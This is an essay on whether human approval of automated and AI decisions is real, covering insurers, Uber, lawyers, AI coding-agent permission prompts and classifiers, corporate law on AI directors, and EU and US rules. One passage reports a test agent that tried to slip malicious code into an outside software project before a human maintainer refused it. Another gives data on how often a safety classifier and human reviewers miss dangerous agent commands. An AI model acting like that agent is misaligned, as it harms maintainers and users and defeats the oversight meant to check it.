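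### UnitedHealth's predicted recovery times

At UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, the dispute is about pressure on staff to agree with a prediction. Its nH Predict program estimates how many days of care, for instance in a rehabilitation centre, a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), patients and their families allege that the company used the program to deny care that their insurance agreements covered. They say it overrode physicians' judgement and ended cover too early, so families had to pay for care themselves.

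InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee would miss it by granting one extra day. If it applied to the average across patients, she could extend some stays only by shortening others. Either way, she might know the patient well and have the right to depart from the prediction, but lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because her employer would count her disagreement as poor performance. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

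In March 2026, the magistrate judge granted at least part of the patients' requests for more evidence in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents may show how often employees departed from the predictions and what happened when they did.

This case is also unresolved. Becker's reported that a judge had let part of it proceed in February 2025. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed this and restated the theory that UnitedHealth's unlawful use of nH Predict had caused customers to overpay for their insurance. The allegation that the program made decisions that people should have made had not gone to trial.

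### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In the case against Uber, the court did rule on whether human review was real. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud by drivers. Uber said that when the software flagged possible fraud, at least one member of a risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated by hand before the company permanently closed a driver's account.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. The court considered the reviews merely symbolic, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for research on working conditions. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, explains that the judges overturned a lower court on this point and treated the decisions as fully automated, which gave the drivers additional rights under data protection law.

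The court's main difficulty was a lack of evidence. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber did not show that the manual investigations were substantial. After a warning and a temporary block, the team could have contacted the driver, listened to an explanation and only then decided whether to make the dismissal permanent. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team did this.

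That does not mean the staff approved every dismissal without reading the case. But even if an analyst in Kraków had spent an hour on each case and cleared one driver in five, Uber would have struggled to prove it without records of the time she spent or the drivers she cleared. A company that expects to rely on human review in court therefore has reason to record more than a name and a date.

The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Personnel Today. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

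### Two law firms and a brief nobody checked

Lawyers have more training than most approvers and stronger reasons to check, because a court can punish them for what they file. Yet in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, lawyers from Ellis George and K&L Gates filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle a dispute over evidence, described the events in a May 2025 order.

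A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who worked its research into the brief. They didn't know AI had produced it, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases were invented. Wilner found the errors because the arguments interested him and he tried to read the cited decisions.

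When Wilner asked about the two citations he couldn't find, the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief, which still contained at least half a dozen errors from the AI research. They had fixed only the citations he asked about, although two invented cases were good evidence that the other 25 citations needed checking too. Wilner struck out the briefs, denied the request they supported and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100. He did not penalise the lawyers individually.

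These lawyers could check the work, which Cigna's doctors reportedly could not. Looking up all 27 citations might have taken an hour or two. But each lawyer could assume a colleague had already done it, so having several names on a document doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it. Suppose four people each have a 50% chance of noticing an invented case. If they check independently, all four miss it only about 6% of the time. If three rely on the fourth, they miss it half the time, and if everyone relies on someone else, nobody catches it.

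### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents leave a much larger record of human approval, because the software can log every answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for users' approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests and that "approval fatigue" made people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

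Most permission requests are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan is written in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what she wanted. With a permission request, she may have to judge in the middle of a task whether a line of code is safe. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people exercise more control over an agent's direction than over its individual actions. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans, because a user can reject a plan simply to change its scope.

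Many users turn off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

To find out how well people review a coding agent's permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, an AI classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%.

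| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The numbers are small, but people seem to have been least helpful where the classifier failed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful.

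The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits the laboratory findings on automation bias and fatigue.

Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the test probably understates what a careful developer can do, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer who could lose a customer database has more reason to read each request. Anthropic had also described auto mode more modestly before. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted during Anthropic employees' work, and it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving each action carefully.

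Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment, but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own settings. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the review were equally good.

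On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set another default could keep it. The agent goes back to asking for manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In effect, Anthropic moved its typical user from approving actions (in the loop) to supervising them (on the loop), after finding that most people approving actions examined little. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

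### Whether people who approve less intervene more

A person on the loop has control only if she watches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some evidence that experienced users do. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops), while experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and intervene when something needs correcting.

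That is plausible, but part of the rise may come from users who turned off approval requests and now have to interrupt to object, where before they could refuse a request. Their interruptions would increase even if they objected no more often than before. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start. A better test would compare equally experienced users with approval on and off, and count both interruptions and refused requests.

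The Decoder, an AI news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because interruptions nearly doubled but about 91 turns in 100 still ran without one. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much in 17%. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of 100.

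An interruption may also come too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for most mistakes, but it is still one action in 125, and a person watching a fast agent has to notice that action before it happens.

People were less involved where the work was harder. Some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see reviews that its customers carried out later in their own systems, so the true figures may be higher.

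The agent partly made up for this by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A user who waits for these questions can focus on the points where the agent is unsure, but she is then letting the agent choose when she looks, and it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected.

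In July 2026, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into an outside software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits human judgement and good security practice, but warns that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

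## Which decisions must a person make by law?

Few laws require a person to make a particular business decision. Company law in most countries puts people in charge of a company but lets them delegate almost everything and take advice from any source. Other rules protect individuals from some automated decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. Most of these rules require only that a person be able to intervene, not that a person make the decision.

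### What a Delaware board can delegate

Delaware was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Delaware Takes Steps Towards the “AI Corporation”* (2026). Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board either manages its business or directs the people who do. Part-time directors can't choose suppliers or test software themselves, so they appoint officers, who hire staff, and any of these people may use AI.

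Every director must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being, so neither an AI system nor the company that built it can be a director. The board may pass most of its powers to a committee made up only of directors. A committee cannot amend the bylaws, or approve or recommend the steps on which shareholders must vote, such as most mergers, so those decisions stay with the full board. The statute lists no other decisions that a person must make, so a board could let an AI system set all the company's prices, as long as the directors still supervised the business.

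Directors can also approve an action in advance. If they all consent in writing, the consent can take effect when a specified event occurs, up to 60 days later, and any director can revoke it before it takes effect. For example, a board could agree to buy a stake in a rival if an AI system values the rival above a certain price within 60 days. Legally, the directors would have made the decision, although the AI's valuation would determine whether the purchase happens.

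Directors owe the company a duty of care. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that they must inform themselves about a decision and review management's information critically. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight partly overlap with these requirements.

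The duty is fairly easy to meet. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and even then a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages, so an honest but careless director faces little financial risk.

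Directors' duty to monitor the company is part of their separate duty of loyalty, which the charter cannot waive. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Directors of an insurer that automates its denials could face a similar lawsuit if they never asked how anyone checks those denials.

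### Company law in other countries

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other companies can take the remaining seats, but an AI system can't, because it is neither a person nor a company. The Act also requires each director to exercise independent judgment. In a German stock corporation, every member of the management board must be a natural person with full legal capacity.

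South African law has no specific rules on how boards use AI, according to Rehana Cassim's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (allAfrica, 2026). Directors' general duties still apply. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) cites a 1980 judgment that directors may rely on information but must consider it properly and use their own judgment. A director who simply adopts an AI's output risks losing the protection of South Africa's business judgment rule and becoming personally liable.

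Davison also describes a way to reduce that risk. South African directors can delegate to a person or a company, so they can have human experts validate the AI's output before deciding for themselves. This helps only if the experts are able to check the work, because otherwise their approval gives the directors no new information.

### Whether a board that follows an AI has decided anything

In company law, a board that votes for an AI's recommendation has made a decision, even if no director examined the recommendation. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a case about human advice, shows how a court might treat such a vote. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. None of them had read the merger agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. It treated the sale as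 the board's decision rather than the chief executive's, although he had most of the real authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

Relying on an AI may also give directors less protection than relying on people. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care and who seems to be an expert. A director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot and follows its advice probably falls outside that last category, because an AI system isn't a person. But if the finance chief presents an AI-written analysis as her own, the directors can probably rely on it because it comes from a person, even if she never read it, provided they have no reason to suspect that she didn't check it.

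*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes two cases in which Australian judges have started to deal with AI directly. The first, *ASIC v Bekier*, was brought against directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The Federal Court accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers, but objected to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy. It added that technology can help directors understand but cannot replace their judgment. In the second case, two owners of a private company asked ChatGPT how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution, and the judge found that the two had treated the third owner oppressively. Neely acknowledges that neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool.

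Many boards would struggle to meet the Australian court's standard. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reported that boards often use AI without a formal policy to summarise papers and challenge management. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reported that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should stay human-led, and that nearly half of public companies have not formally enabled AI for board work.

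Jørgensen also argues for using AI, because boards depend on what executives tell them and AI could narrow the gap between what executives and directors know. Suppose a director receives 600 pages three days before a meeting, and an AI system finds a lawsuit on page 412 that management's summary left out. She has more real authority over management than she would without the AI. But if all the directors use the same system and it misses the lawsuit, they will probably all miss it. Courts may eventually expect directors to use such tools, since a board that could have found the lawsuit in a minute has a weaker excuse for overlooking it.

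### AI systems with a seat on the board

At least three companies have announced an AI board member. Two were legally only observers, while the government of Kazakhstan elected the third as a member with a vote. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system made by G42. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes the post as non-voting. At its first board meeting, on May 6, 2024, Aiden analysed decades of business data, according to IHC (2024). The post raises no difficulty under company law, because the human directors cast all the votes and are responsible for the result, as they would be if a consultant attended.

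In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected a system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund it wholly owns. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights and describes how it analyses board decisions going back to 2008. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. The board approves large borrowings and acquisitions, so SKAI's vote could affect crucial decisions.

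Kazakh law appears to bar an AI from serving as a director of a joint-stock company. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the country's law on joint-stock companies, which allows only natural persons to be directors. Samruk-Kazyna replied to minority shareholders that a special law on the fund lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that this special law determines who elects directors but does not change who is eligible. His reading seems the better one, given the wording he quotes.

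The fund's descriptions of SKAI also differ. It told the Kazakh stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Its later sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, counts four independent directors, all of them people, and lists SKAI only as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing, describes an "additional member on a pilot basis". That draft lists six people and SKAI, so SKAI's vote could break a tie among the six unless the chairman has a casting vote.

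In practice, people have to act for SKAI. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Ospanov points out that somebody must upload SKAI's documents, configure it and perhaps sign its ballot, and Kazakh directors may not delegate their work. Whoever chooses SKAI's documents and writes its instructions could therefore influence the vote more than anyone intended, without being a director.

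If one of these votes harms the fund, nobody can meaningfully sue SKAI or dismiss it for negligence. Khamidullina adds that Kazakhstan's AI law does not define who counts as a system's developer, distributor or integrator, which makes it hard to decide who pays for damage. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation if a court cancels a decision SKAI took part in.

An AI system can have power without a legal vote. Jain writes in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* that a Hong Kong venture fund gave a program called VITAL a board seat in 2014. VITAL was legally only an observer, but the managing partner said the firm would not make an investment unless VITAL supported it. By that account, VITAL could in effect veto investments, which may be more real authority than SKAI has with its announced vote.

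*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews Zhaoyi Li's argument that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a director's. Jain explains the main obstacle in Indian law, which applies elsewhere too. Courts enforce directors' duties by establishing a person's state of mind and holding the person accountable for it. A court can ask whether a director acted in good faith, but it's unclear what that question would mean for software.

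### Companies without a human manager

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let software run a company by itself. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A founder sets up an LLC, gives it money and writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow an algorithm. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns. If the LLC survives without members, the agreement still binds it, so the algorithm can in effect own property and make contracts.

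But an LLC without members might not survive. Delaware, like many states, dissolves an LLC that has no members unless someone joins or continues it within a set period, usually 90 days. A founder might try to avoid this by making two such LLCs members of each other, but a court could refuse to accept an arrangement that leaves nobody responsible.

There are also practical objections. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) observes that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because nobody can foresee every circumstance and write a rule for it. Fagan expects full automation to come first to narrow businesses, such as a newsletter that collects articles, emails them and takes payment. If the record of its owners were lost, the newsletter could keep running, and nobody would know whom to tax. Fagan proposes that whoever first takes control of such a system should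 own it, and that the government should pay a bounty if the system isn't worth taking.

Delaware may soon offer a simpler way to put an AI agent in charge of a company. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Fasken explains that an AI agent would manage the AIC, which would need no directors, executives or employees. The AIC could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The bill is not yet law, and the legislature returns in January 2027.

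AICs would start in a 30-month regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules. Each AIC's owner would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity. The AI would have to check each activity against built-in limits before acting. The owner would have to swear that it can terminate the agent, report harmful incidents and open its records to the state. People could therefore stop the business even though nobody would manage it.

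Supporters argue that this makes it easier to hold AI responsible. Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity gives courts a "defined target" for damages. Without an AIC, someone harmed by an autonomous agent might have to work out which developer, user or cloud provider to sue. The two writers also point out that earlier company forms were controversial at first.

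But suing an AIC helps victims only if it has money. Suppose an AIC holds $2 million and causes $10 million of damage. The victims can collect at most $2 million from it, and limited liability normally protects the owner from paying the rest. Under the draft, the owner loses this protection if it left the AIC without adequate capital, or used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law. To rely on inadequate capital, the victims would have to prove that $2 million was too little for the risks the owner took, which may be hard if nobody foresaw what the agent would do.

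Critics quoted by Fasken call the AIC a "solution in search of a problem" because an ordinary company with human directors can already use AI agents. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also objects that the official who would run the programme promoted it with the founder of a firm building it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would administer the sandbox, chair the committee that admits companies and appoint two of its ten voting members. Applicants and the public could not challenge the committee's decisions in court under the state's usual administrative procedure.

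### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law and company law treat an unexamined approval very differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or job application can have such an effect. If a bank employee approves a computer's refusals without reading them, the refusals may still count as solely automated decisions.

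The right has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 then guarantees human review only to people who ask for it, and the low expected rate of appeals at Cigna suggests that most may never ask.

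In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much human involvement exempts a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

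Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as applying even when the person at the bank has both the formal and the substantive power to decide. On their reading, the test is whether the score was decisive, which is close to asking who had real authority. A software vendor may therefore be making a decision in the legal sense even though its contract describes the product as decision support.

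The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. In the German court's account, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An employer whose staff follow an AI's ranking in 70% of cases would find it harder to know whether their reliance is too strong. The EDPS suggests a cautious approach: presume that a decision is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system, and apply the safeguards. Its paper offers practical advice and does not interpret the law.

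### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. Its human oversight rule, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The European Commission estimated that high-risk systems make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market.

- *Paragraph 1*: The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
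- *Paragraph 2*: The purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could foresee.
- *Paragraph 3*: The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds some into the product and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.
- *Paragraph 4*: The system must enable the people overseeing it to (a) understand its abilities and limits and notice faults, (b) stay aware of automation bias, (c) interpret its output correctly, (d) disregard, override or reverse that output, and (e) stop the system safely.
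- *Paragraph 5*: If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for some police and border work.

Only paragraph 5 requires human approval. Under the other four, a company could let a high-risk hiring system reject candidates automatically, as long as someone could understand, override and stop it. The GDPR might still forbid those rejections. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act doesn't protect a company under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act concerns the system's design and how the deployer organises oversight, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns what actually determined the decision.

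Another problem is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where the deployer sets the workload, targets and training. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention the bias. A provider may therefore add a warning to the manual and consider its duty done. The trial in which doctors trained in AI still followed flawed advice suggests that a warning would achieve little.

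Enforcement will be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single wrong approval cannot prove automation bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Proving it usually requires many decisions whose right answers are known. In one example, a provider treats a hiring result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. An employer then invites four men out of ten and three women out of ten. The ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold, but with so few candidates the reviewer could reasonably see either discrimination or chance. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine how the company arranged its reviews and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

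The rule may not apply to some systems on the high-risk list. A provider can decide for itself that such a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias is most relevant in these cases, because a system that supposedly only supports a person may in practice determine the person's decision.

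These duties do not yet bind companies. Amendments in 2026 postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for most companies (McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*), and to August 2028 for those whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. McClune complains that nobody has explained exactly who the overseer should be or how anyone will enforce the rule.

### American rules on care, jobs and accounts

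The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 or Article 14, but some states reserve particular decisions for people. California's rule for health insurers, in force since January 2025, is among the clearest. An AI system may help, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, and the decision must take account of the patient's own circumstances. This requires more than Article 14 does, because the professional must make the decision, not just be able to intervene. The rule would still be hard to enforce against a doctor who looked at the file for ten seconds and agreed with the software.

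Employment rules mostly don't require a person to make the decision. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and notify candidates, and Illinois bans discriminatory uses of AI and requires notice, but neither requires a person to approve each rejection. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers rely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

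California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more exactly in rules that apply to significant decisions from January 2027. A business avoids the rules on automated decisions only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The purchasing manager with 200 contracts a day would fail the second requirement for most of them. A business that doesn't meet all three requirements can still automate the decision, but it must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal.

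The strictest American duty to sign something personally comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's procedures for preventing and detecting errors (its internal controls) and that they have evaluated them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the officer does so wilfully.

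If the certification works, it is because the person who signs can change how the company produces its figures. The executives who sign aren't expected to check every invoice, but if an AI system prepares the accounts, they still have to be able to explain how the company would catch the system's mistakes. This duty is quite different from the one Cigna gave its medical directors, who signed individual denials but did not write the list those denials were based on.

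The phrase "as far as they know" is a weakness. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive who relies on an AI system that nobody understands might claim ignorance even more convincingly, although the duty to evaluate the controls limits that excuse.

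### Who takes the blame

The researcher Ben Green doubts that oversight requirements do much good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them. He also found that the policies make matters worse, because the presence of a person makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable. Agencies and vendors can promise that someone will catch the errors, then blame that person for any that are missed.

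Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Companies have no voters, so a regulator would have to do this instead. The evidence requirement could easily be applied to companies. An insurer, for example, would have to test whether its doctors catch wrong denials before it could cite their signatures as a safeguard.

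In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, which was actually stuck open.

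In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to identify her correctly. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring task that Bainbridge had warned people could not sustain.

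The best reply to Green and Elish is that an explicit duty creates evidence and gives victims grounds to sue. Uber lost the Amsterdam case because it lacked such evidence, and part of the Cigna lawsuit survived because the company required a doctor's evaluation. If Cigna had been free to let software deny claims alone, the 1.2-second reviews would not have broken any promise, and journalists might not have counted them.

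This reply is persuasive about companies but weaker about the people who approve decisions on their behalf. It holds when the law makes the company prove that a person really reviewed the decision, as the Dutch court did, or places the duty on someone who can change the process, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. If the law requires only a signature, the company can hire someone to sign, and Elish's warning fully applies. The EDPS likewise cautions against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

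American regulators addressed part of this problem in 2011 with guidance that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. The regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI. The revised guidance covers a conventional model that scores a loan application, but it may not cover an AI agent that reads the applicant's documents and recommends a refusal. Banks must still manage that risk under their general duties, but they have no specific guidance on who should challenge the agent or how.

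## Can boards, trusts and shareholders overrule an AI firm's executives?

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can dismiss their chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then took him back four days later because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Shareholders have less power than directors, since the founders of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet control more than half of the votes on general matters at their companies. An AI firm's crucial decisions can therefore stay under human control even if very few people have a say in them.

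### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

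Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can delay a product because it is unsafe, but they have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can treat safety as a reason in itself. The law allows this caution but does little to require it. Directors meet their duty if they understand the facts, have no conflict of interest and avoid a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve. A board that read a long risk report would almost certainly meet this standard whether it then released the model or shelved it.

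Only stockholders, who stand to profit from the company, can sue over how the directors strike this balance. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investors could bring a case. Someone harmed by a model could not, even though the public purpose is meant to protect the public, because Delaware's statute gives outsiders no claim based on that purpose.

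### Four days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The six directors included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. On November 17 the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chairman.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and heard of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had jobs for everyone. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. The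 staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, then agreed to reinstate Altman. Most of the directors who had removed him left when he returned (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The directors had clear formal authority. A law firm's review for OpenAI later found that they had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. But they could take away only Altman's job title. The company's value depended on people who could leave and on computing power that Microsoft supplied, so the staff and Microsoft had much of the real authority over who ran it.

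The directors were also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors gave the staff hardly any reasons for the dismissal, so employees who might have agreed with them had little basis for doing so.

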